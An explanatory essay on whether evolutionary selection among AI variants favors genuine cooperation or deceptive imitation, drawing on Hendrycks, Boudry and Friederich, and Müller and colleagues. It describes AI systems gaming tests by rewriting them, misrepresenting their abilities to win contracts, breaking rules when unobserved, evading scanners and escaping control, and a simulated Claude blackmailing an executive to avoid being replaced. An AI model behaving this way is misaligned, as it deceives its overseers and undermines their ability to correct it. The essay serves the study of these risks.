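# Whether selection among AI variants favors cooperation or deception

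## How AI variants come to be selected

AI developers make many versions of a system and keep few of them. A company that trains a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software) saves copies during training, trains some of them further, releases one or two, and builds the next model on whatever worked. Users then adopt some of the released models and ignore the rest. Researchers who study this selection borrow heavily from evolutionary biology. Some expect it to produce systems that treat people well, while others expect it to produce systems that have only become good at appearing to.

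A *variant* here is one version of an AI system among several that someone could keep or drop. Variants that descend from one another by copying, further training, redesign or distillation (training one model to imitate another's output) form a *lineage*. The *selector* is whoever or whatever determines which variants continue. A variant's *fitness* is how much of it reaches the next round, measured in copies, computing power, users or influence on later variants. A bad model can therefore have high fitness if it is widely copied.

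### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can change a population comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too (heredity). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the principles can apply to culture as well as genes. The argument also doesn't require scarcity. Two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. This matters for AI because copying a model takes few resources and need not displace any other model.

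Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, easily meet the conditions for selection. They differ because training continues between saves. Later versions inherit the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of the checkpoint they started from, and developers resume training from some checkpoints and delete others.

Fine-tunes, which are models trained further for a narrower purpose, have left a better public record. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and drew their family trees. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a similar snapshot with about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child. One of the trees starts from a Granite 3.1 model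 that IBM uploaded. That model had eighteen children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, which are copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations, a clear example of differential propagation.

Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found that sibling fine-tunes resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which suggests that models change quickly and mostly in the same direction. But they measured resemblance in the models' labels and documentation, such as license, language and task, so their findings are only weak evidence that behavioral traits like honesty are inherited.

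System prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, can also evolve while the model stays fixed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. All ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their system prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced its own. In one market, which charged agents for the length of their output, the whole final population descended from a single founding prompt in eight of ten runs.

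Descent is looser among product releases. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that heredity requires only some similarity between iterations, not literal copying, so a model trained from scratch still inherits its predecessors' architectures, datasets and training environments. Web browsers followed this pattern when Microsoft abandoned Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that market products satisfy Lewontin's conditions but think this implies little, because companies borrow from competitors and redesign in large leaps, which mixes lineages and weakens selection. They also point out that the conditions don't specify who selects or for which traits, so breeding spaniels and breeding fighting dogs both satisfy them.

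### Three stages, three selectors

Selection among AI variants happens at three stages. During training and fine-tuning, it depends directly on a reward function or other scoring rule, which developers often build from human ratings of the model's answers. Before release, the developer chooses among a few finished candidates by comparing their test results, cost and risk, and a regulator can sometimes block the release. In the market, users and buyers choose among products, other developers choose which model to build on, and regulators can ban a product already on sale.

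Different stages of selection can favor different variants. A model that flatters people may score well with human raters but fail a pre-release test for flattery. If the test misses the flattery, the model may then attract users who enjoy it. Selectors also work from different information. A reward function may score a single answer, a developer may have weeks of test results, and a user mostly knows their own conversations. The results of one stage also affect the next round of another, as when a developer trains the next model on what users liked about the last.

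Training differs more basically from the other two stages because most of it involves no choice among variants. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program runs one model on a batch of examples, scores the output, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Choosing among variants, by contrast, changes only how many copies of each there are. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore liken gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to evolution itself.

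*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that one formula describes both natural selection and machine learning. The formula multiplies a push toward better performance by a term for how far the system can move in a given direction. In a population, the push is the statistical slope of fitness on a trait, and the amount of variation determines how far the population can move. As the population narrows toward a single point, the slope becomes a gradient.

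The shared formula doesn't capture how much information each process can convey, or about what. A developer who picks the best of eight finished variants supplies at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter at every step. But the developer can base the choice on something for which nobody could calculate a gradient, such as a disturbing incident in testing. Gradient descent strengthens whatever inside the model produced the high-scoring behavior, which may include unwanted motives.

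### Breeders and open environments

In *breeder selection*, or domestication, people set the criteria and control which variants get copied. In *open selection*, also called the ecosystem or feral scenario, selection arises from the environment and no one controls the copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make this distinction in the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, and argue that selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry is much less alarmed, but he makes nearly the same distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

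By that criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems fall well on the domesticated side because, as Boudry and Friederich observe, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army that selects AI systems for lethality is also domesticating them.

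Many real cases sit between the two. On Hugging Face, many people decide on fine-tunes, but nobody controls the family tree as a whole. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models another mixed case, in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide which of these receive computing power, so humans control fitness but not variation. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but object, fairly, that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

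AI variants whose reproduction people control can also come to escape that control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports an argument by Müller and his coauthors that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) describe deception as one route, since a system that deceives people gains leverage over them and may use it to gain the ability to replicate. So far this is an argument about what could happen. They concede that the self-copying already seen in experiments did not itself evolve.

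### Cooperative, and with whom

A *cooperative disposition* is a stable tendency to act for the good of the people affected, including when nobody checks and when doing so puts the system at a disadvantage. *Apparent cooperation* is behavior that the selector rates as cooperative but that doesn't come from such a disposition. Suppose a developer asks two coding agents to repair programs until they pass their tests. Both agents repair the easy programs. When neither can repair a harder one, the first agent reports that it failed, and the second rewrites the tests so that they pass. Anyone who looks only at test results will prefer the second agent.

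*Functional deception* is behavior that succeeds because it gives someone a false belief, whether or not anything intends it. A host bird mistakes a cuckoo's egg for one of its own, though the egg has no plan to deceive. Similarly, Hendrycks notes that selfishness in the evolutionary sense requires no malice. Apparent cooperation and functional deception often occur together, but not always. If a developer knows that a model's good behavior has never been tested in a hard case, nobody is deceived. Because an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a weak model's clean record is little evidence of its disposition.

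An AI system can cooperate with different parties, and evidence about its cooperation with one is easily cited as evidence about another. A coding agent that rewrites its tests deceives its selector. This kind of deception matters most for whether selection can be trusted, because it corrupts the measure used to choose among variants.

An agent that exaggerates a product's merits to a customer deceives a third party on its user's behalf. The user may know this and choose the agent because of it. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The deceived clients were third parties to anyone running such an agent, but they also awarded the contracts, so the result is partly about agents deceiving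 those who select them.

Cheating other AIs is different from lying to developers. In biology, a *cheat* is an individual that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose study both Hammond and Pilgrim discuss, had language-model agents play a donor game, in which players give up resources so that others can gain. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among agents built on GPT-4o. These results show how the models treated one another under those rules, but they are little evidence of whether either would lie to its developer. Cooperation between AIs can also harm people. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation collusion, as when two pricing agents that should compete keep prices high together.

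### The Price equation

A short formula, named after the geneticist George Price, shows what selection does to any trait. Let *z* be the trait and *w* the fitness of each variant, with a bar over a letter marking the population average. The change in the average trait from one round to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \text{change in transmission}$$

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter and negative when they tend to be less fit. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their descendants, weighted by the parents' fitness.

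In a hypothetical population, half the variants are cooperative, with fitness *w* = 1.2, and half are not, with *w* = 1.0. Cooperative variants are scored as *z* = 1 and the others as *z* = 0, so the average of *z* is the cooperative share. Average fitness is 1.1. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60, and the product of the averages is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives 0.045, so if descendants match their parents, the cooperative share rises from 0.500 to 0.545. A direct count gives the same result, since 50 cooperative variants leave 60 successors, 50 others leave 50, and 60 out of 110 is 0.545. Ten rounds at these rates would bring the share to about 0.86.

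If the two fitness values are swapped, the share falls to 0.455 instead, and if they are equal, it doesn't change. Average fitness is always positive, so the direction of selection depends only on how the trait covaries with fitness. The trait's moral worth and its usefulness to people matter only if they affect that covariance. The environment alone can determine the covariance. Lewontin describes RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube, where an ordinary type and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. After experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so a difference that had given the mutant no advantage now gave it a large one.

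The trait that covaries with fitness may also differ from the one the selector intends to favor. Suppose that of a hundred variants, fifty have a cooperative disposition, twenty-five imitate one, and twenty-five are openly uncooperative, and that the selector gives fitness 1.2 to every variant that looks cooperative and 1.0 to the rest. The next round has sixty genuine cooperators, thirty imitators and twenty-five openly uncooperative variants. The share of genuine cooperators rises from 0.500 to 0.522, but the share of imitators also rises, and the ratio between them remains two to one. Once the openly uncooperative variants are gone, all the remaining variants have the same fitness, so selection stops with imitators making up a third of the population. If real cooperation lowers fitness even slightly more than imitation does, the imitators eventually take over. In Harris's related result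 for self-designing AIs, evolution selects for both genuine capability and deception of human evaluators when deception adds to fitness on top of capability.

Changes during transmission can cancel the effect of selection. In the original example, if careless fine-tuning removed the disposition to cooperate from one in ten successors of the cooperative variants, the cooperative share would end at 0.491, lower than it began. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their market without selection to detect such effects. Average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with ten runs that could have been chance. The equation also extends to populations divided into groups, where selection between groups may oppose selection within them.

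Four positions on AI selection rest on different assumptions about these terms. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favor selfish and deceptive systems over those that serve people. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out visibly selfish or deceitful systems as long as they control the copying, as dog breeders did with aggressive dogs. A third position holds that training rewards behavior, so it rewards friendliness and a good imitation of it equally. According to the fourth, cooperation spreads when enough of its benefits return to the cooperator, and declines when cheats can share them without cooperating.

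## The view that competition favors selfish and deceptive AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will stop choosing systems for their safety. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, even if nobody intends it. In his view, a few careful developers wouldn't prevent this, because others would outcompete them by building less scrupulous systems.

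His main illustration concerns the rules that companies give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents will usually behave alike, but when an illegal act would be profitable and go unnoticed, only the rival's agent can take the opportunity. Over many such occasions the rival's agent earns more, so other companies that compare earnings copy it, even if none of them wants a criminal agent.

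Other harmful traits could spread in the same way. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent built into all of a company's daily operations will outlast one that its owner can easily switch off. Competition also weakens supervision. If an agent has written good advertisements for a year, its owner may stop checking them and give it a vague goal and a bank account. The owner then saves the money that a more cautious rival still spends on reviewers.

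In war, commanders might even accept the danger knowingly. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if they refuse but the enemy doesn't. They may well choose to grant the autonomy. If both sides do so and the failures are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one side loses control, and neither has gained an advantage.

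He also draws on the history of chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and soon surpassed Deep Blue's level, but its moves are much harder to explain. Developers accepted that loss of transparency in exchange for performance. This is decent evidence that competition can select against a safety property, but much weaker evidence that it favors selfishness, since a system can be opaque and honest.

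### Why punishment might not remove deception

Hendrycks argues that retraining or discarding AI systems caught deceiving people removes only those that misbehave when someone is watching. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because people with those tendencies hold back when they expect to be caught. Hendrycks also gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the test. A rule meant to reward clean cars therefore rewarded any car that could pass. Similarly, a deceptive AI agent that could recognize tests would score as well as an honest one.

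He doubts that inspecting a model's internal beliefs would be enough to solve this, citing the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because sincere believers are more convincing. A system that wrongly believed its dangerous plan to be safe would pass an honesty check.

### Why he expects biological altruism not to protect people

Evolution has produced plenty of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and worker ants raise their queen's young and have none of their own. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behavior and argues that none would make powerful AI systems look after humans.

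Reciprocity, in which an individual helps another and later gets help back, works only while each has something to offer the other. People seldom cooperate with ravens, he notes, and AI systems far more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with us. Those systems could still reciprocate with each other.

Kin selection favors helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the recipient's gain, *c* is the helper's loss, and *r* is their relatedness. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Relatedness between an AI system and a human is practically zero, so no gain to the human is large enough. Between two exact copies of a model it is one, so kin selection favors any help that gains the recipient more than the helper loses. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favor each other. Selection between groups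 has a similar drawback, because a group of AIs that supported humans would have to outcompete groups that didn't. Animals that cooperate within their group can also be vicious toward outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

He discusses at greater length the hope that intelligent systems will reason their way to morality. For that to protect people, moral truths must exist and be discoverable, they must be good for humans, and the systems must act on them. Any of these conditions could fail. A utilitarian system, which tries to maximize total wellbeing, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that digital minds should replace them.

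He proposes combining several remedies because he trusts none of them alone. Developers can design better training objectives, including a "moral parliament" in which simulated delegates of different ethical theories bargain and vote. They can also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other neural networks to inspect a model for hidden plans. He also proposes regulation and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that restrains any system trying to dominate the rest. He admits that the coalition would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its AI members colluded against people.

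### Dispositions and capabilities

Hammond and colleagues are more specific about which kinds of competition produce which traits. They distinguish selection pressures from competitive pressures, because nothing evolves when companies compete fiercely with products that never change. They also distinguish undesirable *dispositions*, the traits that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal it has, from undesirable *capabilities*.

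Competition can select for bad dispositions when a system's success depends on its rank. Suppose an agent can give up one point to make its only rival lose three. If its developer selects on the agent's own points, the move loses one point. If the developer selects on the lead over the rival, the move gains two, so selection favors spite. The same can happen when agents have directly opposed goals, such as control of a limited resource. But bad dispositions can also arise without competition. A model trained on human writing may pick up vengefulness, or the common mistaken belief that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss.

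Agents that learn against one another can become more capable because they keep exploiting each other's weaknesses. Developers use this effect deliberately, as when AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Hammond and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents learned to use tools in sophisticated ways by playing a simple game of hide-and-seek. In another, an agent whose interests partly conflicted with those of other agents learned to manipulate them over a shared communication channel.

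The case that competition favors dangerous capabilities is stronger than the case that it favors dangerous dispositions. Buyers want agents that can persuade and model other people's beliefs, and those abilities also make deception possible. Whether an agent will use them against the people it serves depends on its disposition, and there was little evidence about that when Hammond and colleagues wrote. They list as largely unanswered even the basic question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance.

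### When people lose control of copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a related case in *PNAS* (April 2026), but argue that the danger is greatest when people lose control of reproduction. Their abstract in The Living Library lists developments that push AI in that direction, including evolutionary searches over prompts and models, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI-written code for software and robots.

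Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result for useful new abilities. The agents get better at coding, which is also the skill used to produce new agents. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their account and replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents are picked for modification. He is right about this system, which automates variation but not the choice of what counts as success.

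Rana and Singh offer a more precise way to judge how close a system is to open selection. They would look at whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist, how it varies, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents don't reproduce outside controlled settings.

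Müller and his coauthors also stress that developers are not the only ones selecting AI models. Even if a developer favors docile models, a platform may favor engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers favor offensive skill. Later rounds of selection can therefore bring back traits that earlier ones removed. They also argue that the comparison with animal breeding is falsely reassuring. According to one of their figure captions, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers bred for traits that did not affect their control over the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode the developers' control.

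Proponents of this view cite digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves inside a computer, as evidence of what open selection produces. The ecologist Thomas Ray started one such system, Tierra, around 1990 with a single program of eighty instructions. Random errors changed some of the copies, and when memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest and most faulty programs. Ray set no other goal. Parasites of forty-five instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. They copied faster because they were shorter. Resistant hosts evolved in response, followed by hyperparasites, which captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups evolved later, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

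Tierra shows that parasitism and arms races can arise without intelligence or a malicious designer. But fitness in Tierra depended only on making copies. No program could gain by being useful to a person, and the parasites' victims were other programs, so the results are weak evidence about selection by users or developers.

A case from Avida, a similar system, comes closer to the problem of deceiving a human selector. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved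 to stop copying when they received them. He made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting fast lineages.

This was functional deception by programs with almost no intelligence, and it happened even though Ofria chose the criterion and could delete any organism. It happened because the main environment rewarded the trait that his test punished, and the organisms could respond differently to the two environments. It ended once he measured the trait in the main environment.

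Attempts to eradicate an escaped population could have the same problem. Suppose a million copies of a harmful agent are spreading, and a hundred of them have a change that hides them from a scanner. A sweep that deletes 99.9 percent of the visible copies leaves about a thousand, so the hidden share rises from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. A second sweep leaves about one visible copy and a hundred hidden ones. If the survivors then multiply, the scanner will miss nearly all of the new population. AI agents might not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the suggestion that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated species.

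The arithmetic holds only if there is some heritable way to hide. Smallpox never evolved a way to evade its vaccine, and people eradicated it. But nobody could count on an escaped AI population being like smallpox, so Müller and his coauthors want humans to have complete control of AI reproduction from the start. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be banned, though he expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses rather than a catastrophe.

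### What the argument assumes about the selector

Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread, so the argument depends on the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. Hendrycks describes selfish behavior as behavior that increases an individual's own propagation, "often at the expense of others", which leaves unclear whether selfish behavior must harm others. If it doesn't have to, the premise is close to true by definition, and an honest assistant that people copy because they trust it counts as selfish. If it does, the premise needs evidence.

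His examples move between the two meanings. He says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also calls a system selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Such changes may do great harm, but they could happen even if every system were honest with the people who chose it, so they don't show that competition favors deception.

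The survey of altruism doesn't fill this gap either. Kinship and reciprocity explain why one organism helps another when neither decides whether the other reproduces. As long as people control copying, an AI system can spread by serving them without being related to them, as wheat has spread by being useful to farmers. So the survey applies mostly to what would happen after people lost control. To explain how they would lose it, the argument relies on the claim that competition would lead the people selecting AI systems to reward harmful traits or fail to notice them.

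A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that breaking a rule adds *g* to a system's fitness if nobody detects it and subtracts *L* if somebody does, and that the probability of detection is *q*. Breaking the rule then pays on average when

$$q < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times what the violation would gain, honesty is fitter when the detection rate is above 10 percent. Hendrycks accepts this in principle, since the agent in his example breaks the law only when the fines don't exceed the profits.

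His point about conditional behavior makes the model worrying. The relevant *q* is the chance of detection when the system breaks the rule, and a system that can tell when it is unobserved will break the rule when that chance is low. A developer might catch half of all violations in testing but only one in a thousand once the system is in use. The penalty would then have to be 999 times the gain to deter a violation in use.

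Competition can make all three quantities worse. Companies lower *q* when they cut review staff, lower *L* when they can't afford to withdraw a profitable agent, and raise *g* when they pay only for results. The argument is therefore strongest where results are easy to measure, methods are hard to inspect, and a selector who stops to investigate loses to one who doesn't. It applies well to autonomous weapons in wartime, but poorly to software whose buyer can easily check the work and switch suppliers after one lie.

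## The view that human breeding favors friendly AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes selective breeding by humans, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But he predicts its results from the record of blind selection, where nobody chooses and whatever reproduces most takes over. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little in biology, but argue that it is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

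### Degrees of Darwinism

Their framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith places each population in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents and whether only specialized parts of an organism reproduce, as eggs and sperm do but skin cells don't. They also include whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further out. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but don't vary.

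Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Biologists know roughly how often DNA copying goes wrong (in complex cells, at most about one error per ten billion base pairs per generation), but Hendrycks doesn't explain whether new AI variants will come from copying errors, deliberate trial and error or complete redesign. Boudry and Friederich's point that borrowing between companies weakens selection is less convincing. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, as the two mention, but they still evolve antibiotic resistance very quickly, partly because of the swapping.

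Boudry and Friederich's argument depends most on how far intelligent agents direct evolution. Designers can direct it by choosing which variants to make or which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second choice more important, because a breeder with a purpose can use even random variation. On their view, the self-designing AIs that Harris models would still be largely domesticated, since people would decide which lineages get computing power.

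### From dogs to markets

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* by discussing human breeders. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works toward a planned result, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed merely by keeping the animals they like. Both make reproduction depend on what people want. Aggression can help a wolf survive, but many dogs are meek and obedient because owners killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Fox breeders later used a similar method to get tame animals.

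Boudry and Friederich argue that owners' taste already accounts for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears. They allow that the spaniel's genes could technically be described as selfish manipulators that use the ears to get people to copy them, but say this description explains nothing. They find talk of selfish genes useful mainly where no one with intentions is doing the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. If the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would expect much the same result as Hendrycks does. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build their offspring there. They can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest on purpose, or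 that AI systems will escape by accident. Friederich is much more worried than Boudry about AI risk in general.

Proponents of this view argue that even an AI that designed its own successors would not bring back blind selection, because it would choose with foresight. This is true, but foresight protects people only when the one choosing wants what is good for them, and an AI choosing its own successors might not.

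Markets are a harder case because nobody plans the overall result. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. They also cite nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics expected competition between providers to erode safety. Competition can favor safety when customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe companies.

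Plane crashes are public, though, and investigators usually find the cause, whereas an AI agent that falsely reports finishing a task may never be caught. Boudry and Friederich discuss two related ways AI differs from these older technologies. It has far more uses, and so more ways to fail, and its workings are opaque even to its makers. They respond to the first difference by arguing that many uses will also bring many kinds of testing, all by people with some foresight. Such testing makes a drive for dominance less likely to spread unnoticed, but it does less to stop a fault that no tester thought to look for.

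Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shows how such a fault can spread under rules that people wrote. When the market charged agents for the length of their output and had no penalty for wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent over 25 rounds. Agents that skipped their working were cheaper but got more sums wrong, so errors spread even though no rule rewarded them. This was close to Darwin's unconscious selection. A buyer who checked the answers would have stopped the decline, so the result supports Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on the selector, but it also makes the selector's foresight look less dependable.

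### Many breeders

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticized the comparison with domestication in a *PNAS* article. Boudry answered in his essay on the sorcerer's apprentice, which he condensed into a *PNAS* letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. The three replied in July, and Boudry answered them again in *What Does AI Want?*

Their first objection, which Boudry quotes at length, is that his argument assumes centralized control. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Müller and his coauthors think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and the older dog breeds without a central program, often without thinking about it. Because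 they wanted different things, dogs evolved in many directions. A variety of selectors should therefore make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type.

He is right that this isn't blind selection, but the number of breeders who prefer a trait matters less than how many copies each makes. Suppose ten groups of users draw on the same pool of agents, half docile and half aggressive. In nine groups, a docile agent leaves 1.1 successors and an aggressive one leaves 1.0. In the tenth, which breeds agents for attacks, a docile agent leaves 1.0 and an aggressive one leaves 3.0. If every group starts with the same mix and the same number of agents, docile agents leave 1.09 successors on average and aggressive ones leave 1.20, so aggression spreads through the whole population even though nine of the ten groups select against it.

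Boudry grants that platforms and attackers can bring back traits that developers removed. He compares the resulting systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm from cigarettes to the companies' pursuit of profit, not to blind evolution. Müller and his coauthors ask in turn who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry considers the idea that the plant controlled its breeders an empty metaphor, as he does in the case of the spaniel's ears.

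Boudry has the better explanation. If a company breeds a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, the company's motives explain the result better than any selfishness in the chatbot. This is little help to the people affected, because breeding that serves the breeder may harm everyone else. But it matters for the remedy, because a regulator can fine a company or change what it is allowed to sell, as with tobacco, but has no one to fine if the harm comes from natural selection in an ecosystem.

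### Intelligence and control

The most serious objection from Müller and his coauthors is that breeding AI for cognitive ability may erode human control. People stay in control of other animals largely by being cleverer, and Boudry quotes their warning that selection for ability risks "closing the very gap that enables human control."

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In an earlier essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, he writes that a chess program wants to win only in a loose sense, and that its goal covers one game or even one move. It won't resist being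 switched off just before checkmate, even though that prevents the win. Boudry thinks developers should give every AI system similarly limited goals, which would apply only while it is running and always give way to new instructions.

The chess example shows that great skill can exist without any resistance to control. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable system could escape if something led it to try, because a chess program can't write software, find a server or persuade anyone. Coding agents can do all three to some degree. Boudry's observation that language models sit idle until someone asks them something also applies poorly to agents, since an operator can give an agent one instruction and leave it working for hours.

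Neither side has shown that making systems more useful makes them want to escape. In the July reply, Müller and colleagues refer to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. That trade-off is plausible for agents, because an agent that needs no supervision can do more work, but it means their argument is more about systems' ability and opportunity to escape than about their motive.

### Deception, evolved or imitated

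Müller and his coauthors also argued that models are already skilled at deception and have hidden triggers (cues that set off behavior otherwise absent) that survive ordinary safety measures. As a result, they argued, the people selecting models can't tell which ones are safe. Boudry complains that they give no reference. He explains apparent deception as imitation of human writing. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it, found evidence of the executive's affair, and threatened to reveal it. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry objects that the scenario all but dictated this ending. He says it presented the replacement as a kind of death, with colleagues grieving in advance, and that a model trained on human stories continued the story in the obvious way.

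This is a good reason not to count the blackmail as evidence about selection, since no deceptive lineage had outcompeted an honest one, but it doesn't justify ignoring the behavior. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry had already conceded most of this, writing that role-play can be functionally equivalent to deception and that this was reason enough not to give current agents free access to email and bank accounts. Selection could also act on imitated deception. If some variants deceive because they learned it from novels, and those variants score better, the trait will spread.

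Boudry also answers that real deception requires a stake. On his account, a moth's false eyespots are deceptive because the genes behind them spread when predators are fooled. But he claims that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This conflicts with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models and select against the behavior in later releases. If companies penalize the deception they find, undetected deception has an advantage over detected deception, so how well a model deceives affects what they keep.

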